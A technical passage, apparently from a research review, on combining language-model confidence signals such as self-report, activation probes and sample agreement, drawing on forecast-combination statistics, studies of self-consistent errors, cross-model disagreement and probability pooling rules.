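With independent errors, the mixture is clearly better than forecast 1 alone. At a correlation of 0.5, most of that gain is gone. Forecast 2 gets zero weight when ρ = σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.75 here. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) describes a case that meets this condition exactly, in which the weaker forecast is the better one plus independent random noise. The weaker forecast then adds no information to the better one. A probe trained to predict sample agreement could be close to a noisy copy of that agreement.

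Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish two goals for this reason. Combining for adaptation applies when one forecast already contains all the useful information, so a combination can at best match it. In combining for improvement, each forecast contains something the others lack, and a combination can beat them all. In one of their examples, an equal mixture of a forecast that uses the right variable and one that always gives the historical average does worse than the better forecast, however much data there is. If the variable explains half the variance of the outcome, the mixture's mean squared error is 25% higher. Averaging a good probe with a self-report that always equals the base rate would similarly increase the error, because every score would move halfway to the base rate, although the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

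### What several correlated forecasts are worth

Now take n forecasts that all have error variance σ², with correlation r between every pair. Equal weights are best because the forecasts are interchangeable. The variance of the average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

V = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding forecasts shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but leaves r unchanged, so the variance never falls below rσ². By comparison, the average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

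m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the equivalent number of independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) introduced it in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* as part of a more general analysis of correlated estimates.

| Correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
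| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Three signals whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other provide as much information as 1.5 independent signals. Adding more signals with the same correlation can't raise the total above the equivalent of 2 independent signals.

Correlations this high are common among human experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies the paper cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The paper also reports Hogarth's result that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding one with a better individual record.

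### Why right-or-wrong outcomes are different

Applying these formulas to confidence scores with y − p, the mark minus the score, as the forecast error is a problem because every channel's error contains the same y. When an answer with high scores turns out to be wrong, every channel has a large negative error, even if each score is based on different evidence.

Two channels can have strongly correlated errors even when their evidence is completely separate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and each channel gives a high score to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The two channels' scores are independent among the correct answers and also among the wrong ones. A calibrated high score is then 0.8 and a low one 0.2. If the error is the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the score, high and low scores give errors of 0.2 and 0.8 for correct answers, and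 −0.8 and −0.2 for wrong ones. Each channel's errors have a variance of 0.16, and the covariance between the channels is about 0.10, so the correlation is 0.64.

By the formula for the equivalent number, the two channels are equivalent to only 1.22 independent ones, which correctly predicts that averaging them lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.131. This makes the channels look largely redundant, but averaging does not use all the information in them. When both scores are high, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, while the average is 0.8. Using the correct probability for each pair of scores lowers the Brier score to 0.118.

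Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, analyses the same problem for economic forecasts. He splits each forecast error into an unpredictable part, which is the same for every forecaster, and the forecaster's own miss. As the unpredictable part grows, the correlation between the errors approaches 1, but the best weights that sum to 1 do not change, because they depend only on the forecasters' own misses. In the example above, the unpredictable part is the difference between the mark and the best probability from both scores. Subtracting it changes the correlation between the channels' errors from 0.64 to −0.36.

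Elliott also shows that a large unpredictable part makes the choice of weights less important. He simulated three forecasters, one much better than the others, for which the best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the unpredictable part had a standard deviation of 1, equal weights gave a mean squared error 26% higher than estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 3 the difference was 2%, and at 4 or more equal weights were slightly better, because the estimated weights contained errors.

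### Conditional correlation

The solution is to use the conditional correlation, r, which is the correlation between two channels' scores measured separately among correct answers and among wrong answers. Every answer in a group has the same mark, so the mark cannot create a correlation within that group. In the example with high and low scores, r is zero, as it should be for separate evidence.

For normally distributed scores, r leads to a simple formula for the combined AUROC. Rescale each channel so that its scores among wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that among correct answers the standard deviation is also 1 but the means are d₁ and d₂, and that r is the same in both groups. The distance d between the two means, in standard deviations, is often written d′ ("d-prime"). The difference between a random correct answer's score and a random wrong answer's score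 is then normal with mean d and variance 2. The probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To combine the channels, keep score 1 and remove from score 2 whatever score 1 already predicts, which leaves score 2 − r × score 1. Within each group, this remainder is uncorrelated with score 1 and has variance 1 − r². Its means in the two groups differ by d₂ − rd₁. For uncorrelated normal scores, the squared distances add:

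d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − rd₁)²/(1 − r²) = (d₁² + d₂² − 2rd₁d₂)/(1 − r²).

The middle expression shows channel 2's contribution, which is zero when r = d₂/d₁. This corresponds to the point where a forecast gets zero weight in the Bates-Granger formula.

The table covers two channels with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 (d₁ = 1.19 and d₂ = 0.74). It gives the best weight on the weaker channel when the stronger one has weight 1, the AUROC with that weight, and the AUROC from simply adding the two rescaled scores.

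| Conditional correlation | Best weight on weaker channel | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.839 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.802 | 0.785 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.776 |
| 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.810 | 0.764 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | 0.841 | 0.758 |

Even when the two channels draw on completely separate evidence, adding the weaker one raises the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.84. The gain is negligible at a correlation of 0.5 and zero at 0.62. Weighting the channels equally does worse than using the stronger one alone once the correlation passes about 0.32.

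Hogarth's point about choosing experts also applies here. Suppose the channel with an AUROC of 0.80 could be paired with either of two others. The first has an AUROC of 0.78 and a conditional correlation of 0.7 with the original channel, and the second has an AUROC of 0.70 and a conditional correlation of zero. Adding the first would raise the combined AUROC to 0.81, while adding the second would raise it to 0.84, even though the second is weaker on its own.

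The formula matches simulation results in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* for two predictors whose means differed between cases and controls by 0.5 and 1 standard deviations. Both give an AUROC of 0.795 at a conditional correlation of −0.1, 0.777 at 0.1 and 0.770 at 0.2.

For n equally good channels, the combined d′² is d² × n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Clemen and Winkler's number therefore applies to right-or-wrong outcomes, provided that r is the conditional correlation and the number multiplies d′². Three channels that each have an AUROC of 0.75 would reach 0.88 if r were 0, but only 0.80 if r were 0.5. If r stayed at 0.5, adding more channels could not raise the AUROC above 0.83. In statistics, d′² is called the squared Mahalanobis distance between two groups, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses this distance to explain Clemen and Winkler's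 result.

A low correlation does not show that a channel has information of its own, because noise also lowers correlation. In Broomell and Budescu's model, less reliable judges agree less with each other. A noisy copy of the 0.80 channel with an AUROC of 0.70 has a conditional correlation of 0.62 with the original, and a noisier copy with an AUROC of 0.60 has a correlation of only 0.30. Neither copy adds information to the original, so r should be compared with d₂/d₁, not zero. The low correlation between raw self-reports and probe scores in Ghosh and colleagues' audit is therefore weak evidence that the two channels complement each other.

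The formula also assumes that r is the same among correct and wrong answers, which may not be true. Two channels' scores might nearly always match when the answer is correct but often differ when it is wrong. A large gap between the scores is then a warning sign, whichever score is higher, and a weighted sum cannot use it. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, found this kind of gain in medical tests, where a new test could improve on a standard one if the two were highly correlated in only one group, such as patients with the disease. But they needed studies with many subjects to exploit such patterns, and a few dozen wrong answers from a language model would probably be too few. Self-reports that bunch at 90 and 95 are also far from normally distributed, so AUROCs from the formula are only a rough guide for that channel.

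### Negative weights

In both tables, once the correlation passes the critical point, the best weight on the weaker source turns negative and the combination starts to improve again. At a conditional correlation of 0.9, the two channels together do as well, in theory, as they would with separate evidence. A negative weight on self-report would mean that, for a given probe score, the estimate falls as the model reports more confidence.

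A negative weight can make sense when forecasts are highly correlated. Radchenko and colleagues explain that such forecasts tend to be too high together or too low together. If the less reliable forecast is 90 and the better one is 100, both are probably too low, and the less reliable one is probably further off. A good combination is then above 100, which requires giving the less reliable forecast a negative weight. Something similar could happen if self-report and a probe score both rose with the familiarity of a topic, whether or not the answer was right. If self-report measured mainly familiarity, subtracting some of it from the probe score would leave a cleaner measure of correctness.

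The gain is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two similar scores. Suppose the conditional correlation between the channels with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 is 0.8, but the estimate from the marked answers is 0.9. The weight on the weaker channel would then be −0.63 instead of −0.35. The predicted AUROC would be 0.841, but the true AUROC would be 0.794, which is worse than using the stronger channel alone. If the correlation is estimated from 20 answers, its standard error is about 0.08, so an error of this size is quite likely. Radchenko and colleagues point out that the weights are most unstable when two forecasts have nearly equal variances and a correlation near 1. A tiny change in the estimates can then flip a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative.

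The usual response is to set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this often helps by making the weights more stable, but that zero is an arbitrary cut-off. When they tuned the cut-off on economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, the combination improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. With only a few hundred marked answers, dropping a channel that gets a negative weight is probably safer.

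### Noise and shared misconceptions

A channel can give a wrong answer a high score because of noise, such as which samples the model happened to produce, or because of a misconception stored in the network. A misconception affects every sample and may affect the other channels too.

Sample agreement shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time. There is a 22% chance (0.6³) that three further samples will all repeat it, giving it a perfect agreement score. With ten samples, the chance falls to 0.6%. But if the model gives that answer every time, agreement is perfect however many samples are drawn. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats its answer, but they cannot show whether the answer is true. In the Meyer study, some of the errors that every sample repeated may have been repeated by chance, and more samples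 would have revealed which.

In the variance formula, taking more samples shrinks (1 − r)/n but does not change r. Broomell and Budescu describe the two extremes, citing work by Wallsten and Diederich on human judges. If the judges' estimates are independent once the truth is fixed, their average becomes steadily more diagnostic as more judges join. If all the judges have the same underlying probability in mind and differ only through random error, their average instead converges on that probability, which may be wrong. Repeated samples from one network are much closer to the second extreme.

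Agreement therefore has to be tested as a signal in each setting. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared the judgments of human expert panels with the true values and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. Agreement among a language model's samples does predict correctness to some extent, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

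Some shared errors can be corrected because they follow a pattern visible in past results. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) relies on the fact that economic forecast errors tend to persist over time. It found that correcting the average of professional forecasts, with a coefficient of about 0.5, often made it materially more accurate. For a language model, the equivalent might be a subject in which all three channels are overconfident. Marked answers in that subject would show the overconfidence, and recalibration could correct the average. A single false date can't be detected this way unless the marked answers include it or similar errors.

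### The highest confidence that shared errors allow

Shared misconceptions also limit how confident a combined estimate can justifiably be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Of the 20 errors, 14 receive a low score from at least one channel, and the other 6 receive high scores from all three. In the best case, all 80 correct answers also receive high scores, and the combination identifies the 14 errors perfectly. That leaves 86 answers with high scores, 80 of them correct. If nothing in the scores separates the 6 errors from the correct answers, the right confidence for the whole group is 80/86, or 93%.

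A combined score of 99% for these answers would be overconfident, even if all three channels give 99%. The same 6 errors also limit the AUROC and the Brier score. At best, each correct answer ranks above 14 of the 20 errors and ties with the other 6. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC cannot exceed (14 + 3)/20, or 0.85. The Brier score cannot fall below 0.056, compared with 0.16 for always stating the base rate.

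If a share b of all answers is correct, and a share s is wrong but looks just like the correct answers on every signal, the ceiling is b/(b + s).

| Errors that every channel misses, per 100 answers | Highest justified confidence at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 80% |

The channels together would have to catch 96% of the 20 errors, or all but 0.8, to justify 99% confidence. If every channel misses all 20, the ceiling equals the base rate and the scores are useless. The ceiling also falls if some correct answers get low scores. For example, if the top group has 60 correct answers and 6 errors, the ceiling is 91%.

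No choice of weights can raise this ceiling, because any formula gives the same result for answers with the same scores. A signal that scores the 6 errors differently from the correct answers would help. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* recommends training experts in ways that make their opinions relatively independent. For a probe, this could mean including many self-consistent errors in its training data, so that it can learn what distinguishes them from correct answers. If the activations contain no such difference, the missing information has to come from outside the model, such as from a document search or another model with different training data.

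## How far the three channels fail on the same questions

The number of wrong answers that score high on all three channels limits how much confidence a combined estimate can justify. Most published evidence covers only one or two channels at a time. The best-documented failure is in sample agreement, which gives a high score to any error the model repeats across samples.

### Measuring the overlap

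Differences between tasks can make two channels look far more alike than they are. Suppose a model gets 80% of trivia questions and 20% of hard mathematics questions right, and neither channel's scores separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. Recalibrating both channels separately on each task will give every trivia answer a score of about 0.8 and every mathematics answer a score of about 0.2. Across the two tasks, the two channels' scores will therefore have a correlation close to 1.

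This is the main reason why the correlation between self-report and probe in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration within each cell (one model on one task). A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose both channels have the same average score in each cell, and a share B of each channel's variance lies between cells. Then

pooled correlation = B + (1 − B) × correlation within cells.

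With a correlation of 0.09 within cells, B = 0.81 is enough to produce 0.83. This is only approximate, because the formula applies to ordinary correlations and the audit used rank correlations.

The raw figure of 0.09 isn't a good measure of overlap either, because most self-reports were 90 or higher and the probe predicted inconsistency rather than correctness. The audit therefore doesn't show how strongly self-report correlates with a probe for correctness.

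A proper measure of overlap is the conditional correlation, computed within each task and then averaged over tasks. Estimating it requires a fair number of wrong answers, since with only 20, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23.

It helps to count the wrong answers that all three channels score highly, because the ceiling on confidence depends only on errors at the top of the range, whereas a correlation covers all the scores. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers and each channel scores 30 of them highly. If the channels missed errors independently, all three would miss about 0.3³ × 100, or 2.7, of the same ones. An actual count of 15 would show that they tend to miss the same errors. A high score should be defined relative to the channel and task, for example as the top half of that channel's scores. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would have found almost no shared errors in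 the Ghosh audit, because the recalibrated self-reports rarely exceeded it.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well several scores separated these errors from correct answers, and repeated the test with an equal number of other errors.

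For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. The table gives averages over four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Score | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
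| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe from the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe from the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, a correct answer can at best tie with it. The AUROC is then half the share of correct answers with zero entropy, so an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of correct answers had zero entropy.

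Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Agreement would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

In the study by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight were unanimous, which suggests that stronger models repeat errors too. The unanimous errors include one about a boxer and another about the origin of ambulances.

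Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at wrong answers to which the model had assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. When they drew ten new samples, Mistral-7B repeated 83% of these errors at temperature 0.5, 68% at 0.7 and 44% at 1. Raising the temperature did little to make agreement a better signal, presumably because correct answers became less consistent too. Among high-probability answers, the AUROC of agreement was 0.53 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at 1.

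Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. In five pairs of models, the chat version made 10 to 35 times as many high-probability errors as its base version. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper reports both 1,366 and 1,630 such errors for Mistral's chat model, but the increase was large in every pair.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

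Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions each answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode, with the same weights and prompts across modes.

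Althoubi measured repeated errors with a collision index. If a question has n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and three of them are 12 while the other two are 15 and 20. Then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five were 12, C would be 1. Althoubi averaged C over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

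The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A question is "mostly wrong" if fewer than half of its answers were correct.

| Questions | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
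| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

The index also rose on all five sets for the larger model, so it rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Reasoning also reduced the variety of answers. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without.

One objection is that the two modes made errors on different questions. With reasoning on, the smaller model had at least two wrong answers on only 25 MATH-500 questions, compared with 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions where both modes had at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few questions left, but the index rose in all nine others, by a median of 0.12. Only three of the nine increases were statistically clear on their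 own, so the best evidence is their consistent direction.

Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of mostly wrong questions fell from 37% to 14%. In every comparison, it fell by a larger factor than the collision index rose. Reasoning therefore probably reduced the total number of repeated errors, even though each remaining error was more likely to be repeated. Fewer repeated errors should raise the maximum confidence that is justified.

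With reasoning, though, agreement became slightly worse at ranking answers. For the smaller model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets combined.

### Errors that recur across prompts

If all the samples come from one prompt, a repeated error might be due to the prompt's wording. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family.

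On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Ding called a result confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. Half of the questions had a confidently wrong result for at least one participant, and 28% had one for everyone who tried them. Changing the prompt therefore often failed to remove the error. However, only two or three participants typically tried each question with a given model, which makes the 28% less striking. Some of the official answers may also be wrong.

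The order of the options can also make samples agree. If a model tends to avoid option D, every sample has that bias when the order is fixed. Ding tested this by shuffling the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order for 56%. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but both models chose D only about 15% of the time, before and after shuffling.

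This kind of shared error is easy to remedy, unlike a false fact stored in the network. Changing the order of the options between samples should make answers that depend on position disagree. Position bias might also contribute to Althoubi's multiple-choice results, since reasoning could change how strongly a model prefers certain positions, but it cannot explain the increases on open-ended mathematics.

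### What the other channels catch

Probes detected self-consistent errors better than any other single-model score that Tan and colleagues tested. The probes' average AUROC of 0.81 may overstate how well a general-purpose probe would do, because they were trained only on correct answers and self-consistent errors. A general-purpose probe would be trained on a mixture of errors and might learn mainly to recognise the easier ones. The average also fell to 0.75 when the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

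Huang and colleagues found similar results among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Logistic-regression probes on three versions of Mistral-7B had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82, with the best results near the last layer. Part of this performance may come from detecting the type of question. Among high-probability answers from Mistral's chat model, 72% of the errors but only 50% of the correct answers came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. If the probe's data had the same proportions, a classifier given only the source dataset of each question would have an AUROC of about 0.61.

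Final-layer entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads probability over possible next tokens, also contained some information that agreement lacked.

| Score, among high-probability answers | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Agreement was at a disadvantage here because samples usually match when the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, whereas entropy can still reflect small differences. Rejecting the 20% of high-probability answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Average token probability was also a weak signal for the self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' study, with an AUROC of 0.56.

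Self-report may catch many of these errors in stronger models. The Meyer study doesn't give the self-reports for the unanimous errors separately, but its AUROCs limit how high they could have been. DeepSeek's self-report had an AUROC of 0.956 with nine errors, so errors ranked, on average, below 95.6% of the correct answers. The shortfalls from 100% add up to 9 × 4.4, or about 40 percentage points. Even if the four unanimous errors accounted for all of that, they would still rank below about 90% of the correct answers on average. The same calculation gives at least 75% for Sonnet's two unanimous errors.

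These are only six errors, and self-report is much less informative in small models that state at least 95% confidence almost every time. Still, the calculation shows that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample without reporting high confidence in it. None of these studies counted the errors that self-report, agreement and a correctness probe all missed, so the best performance possible from combining all three is unknown.

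### Different methods with nearly the same ranking

Adding scores doesn't necessarily add information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four tasks and three older open-weight models. The seven with the highest average AUROC fell into three clusters based on how similarly they ranked the same answers.

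| Cluster | Scores | What they use |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | MSP, CCP, CocoaMSP, SentenceSAR | The probability of the answer, in some cases adjusted for meaning or for differences between samples |
| Length and attention | Token count, AttentionScore | The length of the answer and the network's attention weights |
| Contradiction | Eccentricity | How much the sampled answers contradict each other |

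MSP is the probability of the whole answer. CCP uses a second model to check whether alternative tokens would change the meaning, and CocoaMSP adjusts MSP according to how much the samples differ. The three still had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with each other. If their conditional correlation were also 0.78, and they were equally good, together they would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent signals. SentenceSAR was less strongly correlated with them.

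Token count and AttentionScore correlated at 0.61, possibly because AttentionScore adds up contributions from every token. Eccentricity correlated only weakly with the other six. Since it measures disagreement among samples, this suggests that samples and token probabilities can provide different information.

Agnimo and colleagues warn that these correlations don't show whether combining the scores would work better. The correlations mix correct and wrong answers, and a score can have a low correlation with the others because it is noisy. The correlations are more useful for ruling out duplicate scores. Someone who already has MSP should check that CCP improves the estimate before adopting the additional model.

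### Errors that a second model can detect

Some of a model's errors may look correct on all of its own confidence signals. A second model can help if it makes different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score using only the models' text. They measured how similar pairs of answers were in meaning and computed

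own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers,

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models,

cross-model term = total disagreement − own disagreement.

If a model always gives one answer and the other models give different ones, the disagreement among its own answers is zero but the cross-model term is high. The two terms add up to the total, so the final score measures how much the model's answers differ from the group's.

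One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Sample agreement is least able to help with the 5% of answers where a model's own samples disagreed least, but among these answers the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

Two samples from each of five models gave a higher average AUROC than ten samples from one model on every task, by up to 0.15, so the gain did not come from taking more samples. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, using total disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

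The cross-model term was often weak alone but still improved the combined estimate. One way to compare the scores is to accept answers from most to least confident and average the error rate of the accepted answers over all stopping points. On trivia, this average was 0.343 with the cross-model term alone, 0.254 with disagreement among the model's own answers, and 0.208 with both.

The method works best when a question has one correct answer and wrong answers vary. It did poorly on summaries, where models can disagree because many summaries are good. The gain was also small on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers, but the models may also have learned some of the same misconceptions.

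Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two models' probe scores. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, or from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other question set.

Part of this gain came from using larger models, but small ones helped too. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. The table shows the results for two different second models, each with about 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the conditional correlation that would produce the combined result under the formula for normally distributed scores.

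| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Implied conditional correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.61 |

The two small models were equally good on their own, but the one from a different family helped more. The difference is small and comes from one set of questions, so the correlations are only rough estimates. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on the original model's probe was zero, so the original model's activations apparently added nothing useful to those of the larger model.

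Models from different developers can still share errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their choices were unrelated. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 (67%, against an expected 31%) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, against an expected 27%), though the Opus result could be chance. These rates aren't comparable with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong and each question had three wrong options. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, although a faulty answer key may explain some of these.

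## Choosing the formula that combines the scores

The same three scores can justify very different estimates, depending on how much evidence the channels share. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the channels give one of its answers calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging the scores gives 0.73, and averaging their log-odds gives 0.76. But if each channel has separate evidence, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.93.

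Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the situation in which each common formula returns the correct probability. They also simulate how much using a formula in the wrong situation worsens the estimate.

### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the scores,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

with weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1. Equal weights give (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73.

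Averaging is correct when the scores describe alternative cases and only one case applies. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a question about "Cambridge" may mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim is 30% likely to be true of one city and 80% likely to be true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the claim is 55% likely to be true. If one reading is more likely, it gets more weight. Confidence channels rarely describe alternative cases, because they all score the same answer to the same question.

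With the linear pool, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the scores' squared errors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) proves this for repeated forecasts by one model. If the answer in the example is correct, the three scores have squared errors of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.087, while their average has a squared error of 0.071. A single score can still do better than the average, as 0.9 does here.

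### Multiplying the odds

If the channels have separate evidence, the evidence should add up. This is easiest to see with odds, p/(1 − p). A base rate of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 before anyone reads a channel. Dividing the odds from each channel's score by 1.5 leaves only that channel's evidence.

| Score | Odds | Odds divided by base-rate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |

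The last column is a likelihood ratio. A value of 6 means that this reading is six times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Multiplying the base-rate odds by all three ratios gives 1.5 × 6 × 1.56 × 1 = 14, which is a probability of 14/15, or 0.93. In general, for n channels with odds o₁ to oₙ and base-rate odds o_b,

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o_bⁿ⁻¹.

The formula is exact if the scores are all calibrated, share the same base rate, and are independent of each other among correct answers and among wrong answers.

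The score of 0.6 equals the base rate, so it contains no evidence about this particular answer. It rightly has no effect when the odds are multiplied, but adding it to the linear pool of the other two scores lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.73.

The division is needed because every calibrated score already includes the base rate. Multiplying the three odds without dividing counts the base rate three times and gives 0.97. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a similar example with a base rate of 0.8 and two forecasts of 8/9. Counting the base rate twice gives 0.985, but the correct probability is 0.941.

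When a model is usually right, failing to correct for the base rate can make evidence against an answer look like evidence for it. Suppose the base rate is 0.9 and two channels with separate evidence both give 0.8. Each score is below the base rate, so each is evidence against the answer. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the base-rate odds gives 4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.8, a probability of 0.64. Without the division, the result would be 0.94, which is above the base rate.

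### Averaging the log-odds and extremizing

The log-odds pool adds up weighted log-odds:

log-odds of p = w₁ × log-odds of p₁ + … + wₙ × log-odds of pₙ.

The log-odds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. Their average is 1.15, which converts back to a probability of 0.76. This average is correct when the scores are calibrated and every channel has the same evidence, because the scores are then equal. Tammet and colleagues also show that, with a base rate of one half, it is correct for two sources that have separate evidence and both double their log-odds. For example, such a source reports odds of 16 when its evidence supports odds of 4. Averaging halves the sum of the two reported log-odds, which cancels the doubling.

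Averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds are two settings of one formula. Write L for log-odds and b for the base rate. Then

L(p) = L(b) + γ × average of [L(pᵢ) − L(b)].

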